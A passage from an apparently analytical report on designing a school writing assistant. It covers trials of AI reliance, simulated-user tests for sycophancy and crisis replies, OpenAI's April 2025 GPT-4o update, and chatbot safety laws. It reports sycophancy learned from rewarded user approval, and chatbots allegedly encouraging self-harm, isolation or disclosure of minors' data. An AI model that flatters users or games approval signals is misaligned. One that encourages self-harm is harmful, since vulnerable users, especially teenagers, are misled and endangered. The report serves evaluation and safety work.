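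About 84% of these users mainly used ChatGPT for practical tasks, so the results are relevant to products other than AI companions. Some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have got from AI. A student with a writing assistant might stop asking a classmate to read her drafts, and so talk to that classmate less.

The effect was larger among people who had been using ChatGPT for longer, but did not depend on how much they used it each day. A trial with new users could therefore miss changes that develop as the product becomes part of their routine.

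The experiment has weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in and may have guessed what the researchers expected. The study excluded people who would not give up AI for $40 a week, probably including some of the most dependent users. By the final survey, 26% of the one-day group had dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group, who stood to earn a much larger bonus. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for the dropouts and got similar results.

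| Trial | What the researchers assigned | What participants had chosen or could choose |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Text or voice, and the kind of topic | How long to talk each day |
| Kirk and colleagues | The model's warmth, the topic and its memory | What to reveal, and whether to say goodbye |
| Zhao and colleagues | One day or two weeks without AI | How long they had already been using ChatGPT |

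For the writing assistant, the team could turn the memory on in some randomly chosen classrooms and leave it off in others. Students would use the assistant as much as they liked, and the team would compare the two groups, including every student regardless of how long they used it. The team would treat time spent with the assistant as one of the outcomes and not adjust for it.

### How a simulated conversation works

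A school trial takes months, and the team may change the assistant every week. Simulated conversations let it test each change in the following way:

1. The team writes a persona and a situation, such as a fifteen-year-old who is proud of a weak essay and wants praise.
2. A language model, the simulated user, plays that student and writes the first message.
3. The assistant replies, as it would to a real student.
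4. The two continue for a set number of turns, with each message responding to the conversation so far.
5. Another model grades the conversation, using written definitions of the behaviour the team is looking for.

The team repeats this with many personas and counts how often the behaviour occurs.

AnthroBench, the test of human-like behaviour by Ibrahim and colleagues, is a well-documented example. The researchers wrote 120 opening questions designed to invite it, such as what the AI had most enjoyed doing as a child, and had a model adapt each one to eight situations. Three grading models from different companies checked each reply three times for 13 behaviours, and a behaviour was recorded only if at least two of the models found it. This grading required more than half a million ratings for each system. For the fourteenth behaviour, the use of first-person pronouns, the researchers used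 a simple count.

The grading models agreed with human raters about as well as the human raters agreed with each other. The 1,101-person experiment also supported the test as a whole. Participants gave the more human-like version of the chatbot higher ratings and were more likely to describe it in words that suit a person. But the researchers had deliberately made the two versions very different, so the experiment doesn't show that people would notice the smaller differences between ordinary commercial systems, which had similar scores.

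### Testing for sycophancy and reliance

A model that corrects a mistake once may give in when the user insists. Cheng and colleagues' comparison of models with Reddit voters used single posts, so it could not detect this. The writing assistant's team could have a simulated student give the wrong date for a battle, repeat it, say that her teacher agrees, and then get upset. The grading model would record when, if ever, the assistant accepts the wrong date.

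*Lost in Delusion* (2026) uses a similar approach to study a more dangerous kind of agreement. It simulates 30 personas in 16-turn conversations, with and without a delusional belief, and varies how their distress develops. Comparing these conversations can show whether a chatbot responds less safely when someone describes their distress through a delusion. Human annotators also rated the simulated messages. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their ratings matched the intended level of distress fairly well (0.81) but the intended delusion less well (0.57). Some messages may therefore not have expressed the delusion clearly, which could explain some of the cases where a chatbot missed it.

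Emotional reliance is harder to simulate because it develops over weeks. A model playing a lonely student cannot become lonelier or stop seeing friends. Testers can only count replies that might encourage reliance, such as those that say the assistant missed her or discourage her from talking to anyone else. The trial by Kirk and colleagues gives some reason to count them, since warmer models did increase attachment, but a low count would not prove that students won't become emotionally reliant.

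### Testing responses to distress

A test with one explicit message, such as "I want to kill myself", is easy to grade but doesn't cover people who reveal their distress gradually. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) reports that most evaluations present distress in a single message, and that the few that vary how distress appears mostly concern suicide.

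It describes one exception in which simulated users gave indirect signs of suicidal intent over 15 turns, such as plans to visit a forest in Japan known for suicides. GPT-4o referred to the risk in 8.3% of its responses and GPT-5 in 41.7%. In another study, models were more likely to acknowledge the risk after several disclosures, but 14% of responses still encouraged the user to keep chatting. A reply can therefore acknowledge a student's distress without directing her to someone who can help.

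It also matters who speaks last in a simulated conversation. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) used 90 simulated conversations and always gave the chatbot the last turn. Otherwise, if a simulated user revealed the danger in the final message, the chatbot would look negligent even though it had no chance to respond.

*SAFE-Teen* (2026) is especially relevant to a product for schools because it simulates teenagers' conversations about mental health. Ten clinicians reviewed 30 of the conversations, three to each conversation, and decided which criteria applied and whether the chatbot had met them. The researchers compared these judgements with those of two models that might be used for grading. Claude Sonnet 5.5 matched the majority of clinicians in 91% of cases and GPT-6.1 Sol in 89%.

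These figures make the grading look more reliable than it is, because most of the cases concerned only whether a criterion applied. The clinicians had to judge the quality of a response in only 58 cases, and Claude's agreement with them in those cases was 0.66 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That may be good enough to find conversations for a person to read, but not to approve a release without anyone reading them.

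Clinicians also disagree with each other. In *K-Bench* (2026), another test of high-risk conversations, they agreed on the severity of suicide risk 65.7% of the time. The grading model was more consistent with the agreed scoring standard than the clinicians were with one another, but that doesn't show its scores were right. When experts disagree about a third of the time, a single score leaves out their uncertainty about what the chatbot should have done.

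### Simulated users are easier to talk to

*K-Bench* also compared its simulated patients with 50 conversations between real people and a mental health chatbot. None of the real conversations involved risk, because the original studies had excluded people at risk. The comparison therefore supports the realism only of simulated patients who are not at risk, but the test is mainly about those who are.

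The evidence that simulated users differ from real ones is better for more ordinary tasks. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 real conversations with chatbots and had seven kinds of simulated user attempt the same tasks. Real users wrote an average of 150 words over seven turns, while GPT-5.2, playing a detailed persona, wrote 2,102 in the same number of turns. Most of the simulated users also revealed more about themselves, expressed more joy and gave more positive feedback.

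Differences between simulated and real users can make a chatbot seem better than it is. A simulated student might explain that she has slept badly for a month, has stopped eating lunch and feels worthless. A real one might type "idk just tired" and ask for a conclusion. A chatbot that responds well to the first student may miss the second student's distress.

This problem is hard to detect by reading conversations one at a time. In a check of AnthroBench, people rated the simulated user 4.46 out of 5 for human-likeness, higher than they rated the chatbots it was talking to. But Liu and colleagues point out that individual conversations can seem realistic while the whole set lacks the variety of real users. For example, hundreds of simulated students might each be believable, yet all write in full sentences and thank the assistant.

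*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 user simulators on the same tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and showed little realistic frustration, so the AI systems succeeded more often with them than with people.

The errors affect some groups more than others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated customers with real participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulated customers worked least well as substitutes for speakers of African American English and Indian English. Success rates also varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. A writing assistant could therefore pass a simulated test and still work badly for students who write in a dialect.

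These studies of cooperation and dialect used practical tasks, such as retail requests, so the errors may differ in emotional conversations. A team can reduce the problem by basing its personas on real messages that students have agreed to share, and by using more than one model to simulate the user. It can also trust comparisons more than absolute scores. If the same simulated students receive twice as much praise after an update, the team should investigate, even if no real student writes like them.

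### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that, as well as flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of memory, fresher data and more use of feedback from users. After its initial training, a model like GPT-4o produces answers that receive scores, and further training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI added a score based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but people sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main score that had limited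 sycophancy.

Most of the checks before release were encouraging. The model generally did well on OpenAI's stored test questions, including those about behaviour. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. The company's safety tests focused mainly on malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.

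OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model in what it informally called "vibe checks". Some said the model felt "slightly off", and some were more concerned about its tone and style. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy specifically, although the company had discussed that risk for a while. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI's research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process.

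The company therefore had to decide whether to trust the favourable numbers or the few testers who were uneasy. It released the update because the users who had tried it responded well, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting this problem because a more helpful model and a more flattering one can both get more thumbs-ups. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The trial by Kirk and colleagues later supported this explanation, since the appeal of the warmer models was greatest in the first session and then declined. But in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, users of a sycophantic chatbot kept rating it as more helpful for three weeks, so a longer test that asked only whether people liked the model might still have missed the problem.

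The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had around 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a few days was enough to affect a great many conversations.

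OpenAI then changed its checks. It said it would:

- include tests for sycophancy in the release process
- treat problems with behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release
- allow testers' judgement to block a release even when the numbers look good
- in some cases, let volunteers try a model and comment on it before release

The commitment on testers' judgement addresses the mistake most directly, because OpenAI already had a warning but no rule that gave it enough weight. It will also be the hardest to apply, because experienced testers will sometimes dislike a harmless change, and a company under pressure to release can always find a reason to think the change they dislike is harmless.

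OpenAI also said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. Zo's users had asked for similar advice years before, though on a smaller scale. In October 2025, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance, and mental health emergencies other than suicide, to its standard safety tests for new models. That December, Anthropic described its own tests, which included long simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm.

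OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. The writing assistant's supplier could also change its model without notice, so the team should keep its simulated students and run them again after every model change, with someone reading a sample of the conversations.

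## Turning concerns into design decisions and meeting legal duties

Some of OpenAI's testers thought the April 2025 update felt slightly off, but the company had no rule for turning that unease into a decision. The writing assistant's team could waste the findings from its interviews, stories and simulated conversations in the same way, because a finding changes the product only if somebody has to respond to it before release.

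### Should the assistant remember personal remarks?

For each serious concern, the team could fill in a one-page record with six entries. This one is about memory:

| Entry | What the team writes |
|---|---|
| Concern | A student mentions her parents' divorce while working on an essay. Weeks later the assistant brings it up, or a teacher reads it in the stored memory. |
| Evidence | All 18 people in the Design Pal study wanted consent for data collection, and participants minded storage more than analysis on the spot. In Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, memory had little effect on most outcomes. |
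| Options | A: remember nothing. B: remember writing preferences only. C: ask before saving a personal remark. D: remember everything and let students delete items. |
| Choice | B |
| Test | No personal remark reaches the memory in 300 simulated conversations, and a dozen students can find and delete a stored item without help. |
| Who may stop release | The head of student safety, whose bonus does not depend on the launch date |

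Option D would give the assistant the most information to use in a personal essay, but it leaves a fifteen-year-old to protect her own privacy by remembering what she typed in September and going to look for it. Option C is closer to what the Design Pal participants wanted. However, "Should I remember that your parents are divorcing?" would be an odd question in the middle of a history essay, and a student in a hurry may just press yes. With option A, she would have to repeat every day that she wants short sentences. The team picks B because the trial gives little reason to think personal memory would help students much. The trial involved adults and lasted only a month, so the team is partly guessing.

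Option B also has a gap, because an essay about the divorce is a piece of writing, and the assistant might store "often writes about her parents' divorce" as a preference. The team therefore keeps each draft with its assignment and stops the memory from extracting facts about people from the draft.

The choice also has a drawback. If a student mentions skipping lunch in September and again in October, an assistant with no personal memory will not connect the two remarks. The team might accept this because the assistant can respond each time and point her to an adult, who will remember. The team should still note this drawback in the record, along with the evidence that would make it reconsider.

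An assistant that wrongly stores no personal remarks in 300 test conversations may still store some in use. If it wrongly stored one in every hundred, it would still pass the test about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If it stored one in a thousand, it would pass about 74% of the time, and if 50,000 students each made one such remark, about 50 of the remarks would remain in its memory. Some errors are therefore likely to be missed, so the test also covers deletion.

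The last entry matters most when the launch is late. The company could let its chief executive overrule the head of student safety, but only with written reasons.

### Persona and warmth

Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial never rated the warm chatbots significantly more helpful overall, so students would probably lose little with a plainer persona. Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest that a plainer persona would not fix flattery, so the team needs a separate test for praise of weak essays.

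None of those experiments isolated the word "I", so the case for banning it is weak. The team could allow "I" but rule out claims about inner life, such as "I find openings hard too", which suggests an experience that the assistant almost certainly lacks. The assistant could still say "I can't open your sources", because that gives the student accurate information about the product.

Warmth conflicts with the aim of avoiding dependence when a student is in distress. A cold reply to "I've stopped eating" could hurt her, but a warm one may lead her to prefer the assistant to people who could do more for her. One compromise is for the assistant to be kind about her situation, say nothing about missing or needing her, and help her think of someone to tell. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) contrasts an educational companion that celebrates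 an A with one that becomes "sad" when the user fails to log in. Celebrating the grade rewards the student's work, while acting sad punishes her for being away.

The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026) associates sycophancy, human-like design and features that prolong conversations with emotional harm, but finds little scientific evidence so far that they cause it across the population. A team can reasonably drop a feature without such evidence, especially if the feature does little for students' writing.

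### Telling students that it is an AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to design interactive systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a line in the terms and conditions is not enough on its own. Neither is a statement such as "this system uses LLMs" or a generic reference to an "assistant", so the writing assistant's name would not count as disclosure.

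One prominent notice before the first conversation is usually enough, but the Commission thinks reminders are likely to be necessary when users are children or might become attached to the system. Notices for children must suit their age, and the system must identify itself when someone asks what it is or seems confused about it. However, the Commission's guidelines also warn of "banner blindness", in which people stop noticing messages they see constantly.

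The Commission expects disclosure to help people avoid relying too much on AI. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues and by Williams-Ceci and colleagues give little support for this, since neither AI labels nor warnings about bias made people harder to sway. A notice can correct a student who thinks she is chatting with a person. A flag on the quotation itself seems a more promising way to stop her from handing in an invented one, though the team would have to test that too.

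The guidelines also place text auto-completion outside this duty because it is not a direct interaction. But in the co-writing experiments, people's opinions shifted when they saw roughly similar suggestions. A team that replaced the chat window with inline suggestions might therefore avoid the notice requirement even though the suggestions could still shift users' opinions.

Article 50 also applies to the text. Companies must mark generated text so that software can detect it, with an exception for standard editing, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The assistant's new paragraphs therefore need a mark, but its spelling corrections probably do not. Systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

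### Breaks and deliberate friction

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers companion chatbots. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours of continuing conversation that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. WSHU (2025) reports that an earlier New York law also requires a reminder every three hours that the user is not talking to a person.

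Such reminders will miss a lot of use. Participants in Fang and colleagues' ChatGPT trial talked for only a few minutes a day on average, so few would have seen one. Teenagers on companion apps may talk for far longer, but a student who confides in the assistant for fifteen minutes every night could become dependent on it without triggering the timer.

*California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the state's September 2026 bills include limits on chatbot sessions, but Ambrose objects that children can get around time limits by opening more accounts. For the writing assistant, letting conversations end might work better. When the student has finished her essay, the assistant could say so instead of asking another question.

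Friction is a deliberate obstacle that gives people a reason to think. *Designing for Ethical Friction* proposes using it in creative tools and asks how designers can do so without overburdening users or moralising to them. The writing assistant could ask the student to state her main claim in one sentence before it drafts anything, which, unlike a warning, requires her to do something.

A student might type nonsense to get past the question, or switch to a chatbot that doesn't ask one. Some Creative PenPal users preferred the silent version because it was faster, so any extra step may drive people away. To test the question's effect, the team could add it in randomly chosen classrooms and later have all students plan an essay without the assistant. Counting answers would show only how many students got past the question.

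### Checking ages

Protecting minors seems to require knowing which users are minors, which can mean collecting more data about everyone. Ambrose describes how OpenAI estimates a user's age from signals such as how old the account is and when the user is active. Adults whom the system mistakes for minors have to verify their age with a selfie.

Ambrose cites age-estimation service Yoti's rate of 99.3% for 13- to 17-year-olds. If this means the software recognises 99.3% of them as young, it would still miss about 7,000 in a million. The figure also doesn't measure how many adults the software mistakes for teenagers. Ambrose would prefer a "child flag" that parents set once on a device and apps check. This avoids the extra data collection but fails if parents never set the flag.

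LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that the state's new law requires chatbot providers to use several methods of age assurance, at least one of which must not rely on government identification, and to delete the age data afterwards. The writing assistant's users are school students, so its team has an easier option than most, which is to give everyone the protections meant for minors, including the occasional eighteen-year-old. The team's lawyers would still need to check whether a school's enrolment records satisfy New York's rules.

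### Replying to a student in crisis

Under SB 243, operators may let a companion chatbot engage with users only if they maintain a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Operators must publish details of the protocol and, from July 2027, report each year how many referrals they made. That count will be hard to interpret because it could rise if more users are in danger or if the chatbot gets better at detecting them.

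A written protocol does not guarantee good replies. *It's Time for Accountability* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) reports that the nonprofit Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" in October 2026. ChatGPT did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or professional, even though OpenAI had said it wanted stronger safeguards for them. Offering a helpline can also backfire, as when trolls abused the one Zo offered.

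Designers who plan for referral also have to decide who else should know. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for human-like AI services. Under the draft, a person would take over when a user explicitly spoke of suicide, and the provider would contact a guardian or emergency contact. Providers would also have to remind users after two hours of continuous use and get a guardian's consent before minors used emotional companionship services.

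Contacting a guardian could save a student's life, but it could also endanger a student whose guardian is the problem, and students who learn of the rule may stop confiding in the assistant. Ambrose makes a similar argument against a US bill that would collect logs of children's chats. The writing assistant's team could have the assistant explain its limits soon after a student begins to confide in it, offer a hotline immediately, and agree with each school in advance which situations require a call to a trained adult.

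### What the law requires designers to foresee

| Rule | Date | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Applies from 2 August 2026 | Disclose that the system is an AI and mark generated content |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses in education | Applies from 2 December 2027 | Manage risks before and after release |
| California SB 243 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Disclosure, crisis protocol and break reminders |
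| California child-safety law | Signed September 2026 | Annual risk assessment and independent audit |
| New York S9051B | In force from 1 January 2027 | Offer minors none of twelve kinds of unsafe feature |

These laws differ in who identifies the risks. In SB 243, legislators chose the main harms that companies must guard against. California's newer law requires developers to publish their own yearly assessments of risks to children, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026). They must also show how they tried to eliminate those risks, according to Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). The team's harm matrix and decision records would be a good start on such an assessment. According to Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media, AI* (2026), the September package also lets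 families opt out of school laptops, so a teacher may need a version of each assignment that works without the assistant.

Either state's law could apply to a product that nobody sells as a companion. SB 243 covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions, but it exempts bots used only for certain purposes, such as productivity. The writing assistant remembers past sessions and chats about anything, so the company could struggle to show that students use it only for work.

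New York's definition is broader still. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) quotes it as covering generative systems that give "ongoing, adaptive responses" in natural language. A chatbot offered solely for research or technical assistance is exempt only if it cannot respond on other topics. The team could try to qualify by limiting the assistant to essays, but a student who described not eating in a personal essay might then get comments on her paragraph structure and no offer of help. If the team added a crisis reply, its lawyers would have to work out whether the assistant still qualified.

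The features New York bans for minors include pretending to be human, building emotional dependency and encouraging self-harm. As passed in June, the bill also barred chatbots from encouraging children to keep conversations secret or avoid trusted adults, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigned for it. Violations can cost up to $25,000 each, and Levy reports that a company could also have to shut down the chatbot and destroy data.

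The largest duties for schools in Europe have not yet taken effect. The EU postponed the duties for high-risk uses in education from August 2026 to December 2027, the National Law Review reports. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), technical standards and national oversight bodies were running late.

The AI Act as adopted in 2024 requires makers of high-risk systems to consider known and reasonably foreseeable risks, both in intended use and in foreseeable misuse. Public bodies, such as state schools, generally must also assess how a high-risk system would affect fundamental rights before they use it. Systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes count as high-risk. An assistant that predicts a student's mark would be much more likely to qualify than one that only corrects grammar, and one that comments on the student's argument falls somewhere in between. The team should determine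 whether its assistant is high-risk before it promises schools a marking feature.

California nearly adopted a much stricter test. A 2025 bill, AB 1064, would have let companies offer a companion chatbot to children only if it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harmful conduct. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because it might have led to an effective ban on children's use of chatbots (DLA Piper, 2025). His concern was reasonable for generative systems, because a team can show that a harmful reply is rare, but no number of clean test conversations can show that the system is incapable of producing one.

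### Foreseeability and defective design in court

US states have also used older consumer laws. *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports that Arizona, Iowa and six other states filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. The states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safer than it was and exposed vulnerable users to foreseeable harm. Arizona also challenges ChatGPT's design, alleging that it simulated compassion to keep people talking and encouraged minors to reveal personal information. The allegations are unproven, and OpenAI points to its safeguards.

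Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026 under privacy and unfair-practices laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*. In *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, Oberoi (2026) reports that newly public parts of the complaint allege a chatbot told a user worried about their weight to "starve yourself for a week or two". Character.AI has since restricted open-ended chats for minors, and Oberoi could not reproduce the behaviour.

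Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* summarises three other legal theories that families have relied on. In negligence claims, they argue that the company failed to take reasonable care against harm it could have foreseen. In design-defect claims, they argue that the product is unreasonably dangerous even when people use it as intended. In failure-to-warn claims, they argue that the company knew of a risk and did not tell users or parents.

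In many states, someone claiming a design defect has to identify a reasonable alternative design. Suppose the writing assistant's team had released option D, and a teacher then read about the divorce. The decision record would show that the team had considered a safer design and rejected it, though it might also show good reasons for the choice and careful testing. Keeping no record would offer a company little protection, because a negligence claim can also rest on what a reasonable company should have known.

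Earlier complaints can help show what a company should have known. Kentucky's suit includes a March 2025 email in which a user reported a chatbot's aggressive messages to Character.AI's help centre. If the state proves the company received it, the company will find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen similar messages afterwards. The advocacy group CHILD USA goes further and argues that past incidents establish foreseeability "as a matter of law" for chatbots that children can use. Courts may want a closer match between the earlier incidents and the harm in the case.

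Foreseeability is only part of a negligence claim. The family must also show that the company's carelessness helped cause the injury, which is difficult when a teenager was already unwell or had other troubles. The weak causal evidence noted in the Virginia report matters more to such a claim than to a design team deciding what to leave out.

The mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide, sued Character.AI in 2024. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed and treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the conversations. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective or contributed to his death.

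Courts have a rough way of thinking about how much care is reasonable. In a 1947 case about a barge, Judge Learned Hand suggested that a party is negligent if it skips a precaution when

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a one-in-ten chance each year that the assistant's reply to a distressed student contributes to a loss that a court would value at $10 million. Then P × L is $1 million, and failing to spend $60,000 on testing crisis replies would look negligent, provided that the testing would prevent most of the risk. Courts rarely do the sum, and nobody knows P with any precision. But the formula explains why a team cannot dismiss a severe harm just because it is unlikely.

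### A duty of care or targeted safeguards

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to impose a duty of care on chatbot developers and deployers. They would have to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to minors, test for it, and publish the results. Writing for the group, Nonnecke (2026) argues in *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care* that lawsuits provide remedies only after someone has been hurt. Character.AI's bankruptcy filing in October 2026 strengthens this argument, because people with valid claims against a bankrupt company may recover little.

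The group also distrusts voluntary promises. It cites a finding that large AI companies had kept only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. It thinks mandatory risk assessments would probably have led OpenAI to find the crisis-referral failures in ChatGPT for Teens before release. This is plausible because simulated conversations can reveal such failures, but a poor assessment could have missed them.

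Ambrose, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, takes the opposing view. Ambrose argues that "harm" is too vague for companies to know in advance what would satisfy a duty of care. To avoid lawsuits, they might block conversations about eating disorders or sexuality that some teenagers need. Ambrose would rather have parental controls, crisis protocols, disclosure of paid content and clear standards for chatbots that offer therapy. New York's business lobby objected similarly to that state's bill, saying it would "effectively ban minors" from essential tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*.

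Nonnecke responds to the worry about burdens by arguing that reasonableness depends on circumstances, so courts would be unlikely to hold a small startup to the same standard as a large company. This eases the concern about fairness but makes the duty even harder to predict. Nonnecke also points out that safety rules did not destroy the car and toy industries. But regulators can crash the same model of car twice and compare the results, whereas a chatbot may answer the same student differently the next day.

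More detailed wording could reduce the vagueness. The Future of Life Institute's *Safe AI for Kids Act* (2026), a model bill, lists the harms that its duty covers. It requires safeguards proportionate to the severity of those harms and to the system's foreseeable uses and misuses, and it puts users' safety ahead of engagement and revenue. A design team could apply these requirements more easily than a general instruction to prevent harm.

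Ambrose is less persuasive on sycophancy. Ambrose cites Cheng and colleagues' finding that users prefer sycophantic models as a reason not to restrict them. But the same study found that endorsement from a model made people less willing to make amends, so users' preference for these models is part of the problem. Ambrose is right that a legal ban needs a workable definition, since users disagree about what counts as politeness and what counts as flattery. A criterion such as "praises an essay that three teachers independently marked as weak" is narrow enough to test, and a company could adopt it without waiting for a law.

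The two sides overlap on crisis referrals and disagree mainly about harms that nobody has listed yet. A targeted rule is easy to test but can miss the harm it is meant to prevent, as the three-hour reminder probably does for short nightly conversations. A duty of care would cover new harms but lead to more caution and more litigation. No good evidence yet shows which would protect children better, and the New York and California laws will provide some of the first. Neither side says much about students who slowly lose the ability to plan an essay, so the writing assistant's team would have to decide for itself whether that is a reason to stop a release.

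## How well foreseen concerns match the harms that followed

The outcome of a lawsuit can depend on whether a company could have foreseen a harm, but almost any harm looks foreseeable once it has happened. Predictions from before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 are a fairer guide to what people could foresee, because the researchers who made them did not know what would follow.

### Predictions from before ChatGPT

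People have confided in chatbots for decades. Joseph Weizenbaum introduced the simple chatbot ELIZA in 1965, and Brinkman and Grudin describe how a colleague asked him to leave the room so that she could continue a private conversation with it. Abuse of chatbots was also familiar. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after sixteen hours because internet trolls had deliberately prompted it to produce racist and sexually explicit comments.

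Early research on chatbot ethics concentrated on the technology. *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (2017) covered bias, adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model fail), privacy, safety, reinforcement learning and reproducibility. Dependence and attachment were not among its headings. By 2019 some papers addressed the social side, such as *Conversational AI* by Ruane, Birhane and Ventresque (2019). But *Ethics of Conversational User Interfaces*, a 2022 workshop paper, still described scholarly work on the subject as lacking.

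Weidinger and colleagues (2021) made more detailed predictions in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*. They labelled a risk "observed" if it was already well documented and "anticipated" if its likelihood needed more analysis. The first three rows of this table come from the paper's section on harms that arise when users trust a language model too much or treat it as human. The other rows come from elsewhere in the paper.

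| Prediction | Label in 2021 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| People rely on a human-like chatbot unsafely, for instance as a therapist | Anticipated | Many people use chatbots for emotional support, and lawsuits allege that some contributed to suicides |
| Chatbots exploit trust to obtain private information, or become addictive | Anticipated | Arizona accuses OpenAI of encouraging minors to disclose personal information, which is unproven |
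| People hold the chatbot responsible instead of its developer | Mentioned without a label of its own | Air Canada suggested this about its own chatbot, and a tribunal rejected it |
| False legal or medical information causes harm | Observed | Lawyers have cited invented cases in court |
| Criminals use language models for personalised scams | Anticipated | Scams using generative AI followed, many of them with fake audio or video |
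| Students cheat with generated text | Anticipated, in one sentence about fraud | Incident databases include cases, and most cheating probably goes unreported |

The first prediction holds up best. Weidinger and colleagues illustrated it with a chatbot that claims to be a fully qualified practitioner when an anxious user asks for a therapist or a friend. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) cites an October 2025 survey in which 35% of US adults aged 18 to 49 said they used AI tools at least weekly for mental health support.

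We should be careful not to give the 2021 list too much credit for this. It also covered jobs, cyberattacks, the environment and much else, so some of its concerns were bound to match later harms. It gave no probabilities or dates, so it is hard to say what would have shown a concern to be wrong.

### What the predictions missed

The 2021 list illustrates most of its risks with a sample question and a single reply, even in its examples about suicide. In one, a medical chatbot replied "I think you should" when doctors testing it asked whether a fictitious patient should kill themselves, a failure that a team could find by reading one answer.

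Some later harms took many messages to develop. According to *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), the individual replies were fluent, warm and appropriate in context, and the harm came from the effect of a series of exchanges on the user's beliefs, attachments and capacity to act. The paper says that such harms fall outside the familiar categories of toxicity, bias and hallucination (presenting false information as fact). They do, but the 2021 list it cites also included over-reliance.

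Weidinger and colleagues came close to predicting sycophancy. They described a "yea-sayer" effect, in which a chatbot agrees with a user who introduces a harmful stereotype, and they noted that false information can make people more confident in opinions they already hold. They did not predict in either passage that a model might learn to agree with users about almost anything because users reward agreement.

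They also compared chatbots to video recommendations, which can encourage excessive use, but their section on conversation does not mention users withdrawing from other people. *Chatbots Are Not People* (2023), a report by the advocacy group Public Citizen, later warned that chatbots could isolate users, validate harmful thoughts and encourage self-harm, and that young people and those with mental illness were at greater risk of manipulation. The mother of Sewell Setzer III sued Character.AI the following year. COMETS (2024), the ethics committee of the French research organisation CNRS, listed emotional dependence, addiction and lack of interaction with other people among its concerns.

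By then, companion chatbots had already attracted millions of users. Brinkman and Grudin report that Replika had few guardrails and did not enforce its age limits, but nobody paid attention to this until Italy banned it in March 2023. The company then stopped sexually explicit chats, and users said that losing them harmed their mental health. A team that lists only the harms its product might cause could easily miss the harm of removing a feature.

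Other predictions have less support. Weidinger and colleagues cited an experiment in which people disclosed more to a human-like chatbot than to a machine-like one. In Fang and colleagues' four-week ChatGPT trial, however, typed conversations contained more self-disclosure than spoken ones, even though voice is more human-like than text. The 2021 paper also suggested that the biggest disinformation risk was creating false "majority opinions". Researchers still disagree about how much generative AI has changed disinformation, partly because producing a false story is easier than getting people to see it.

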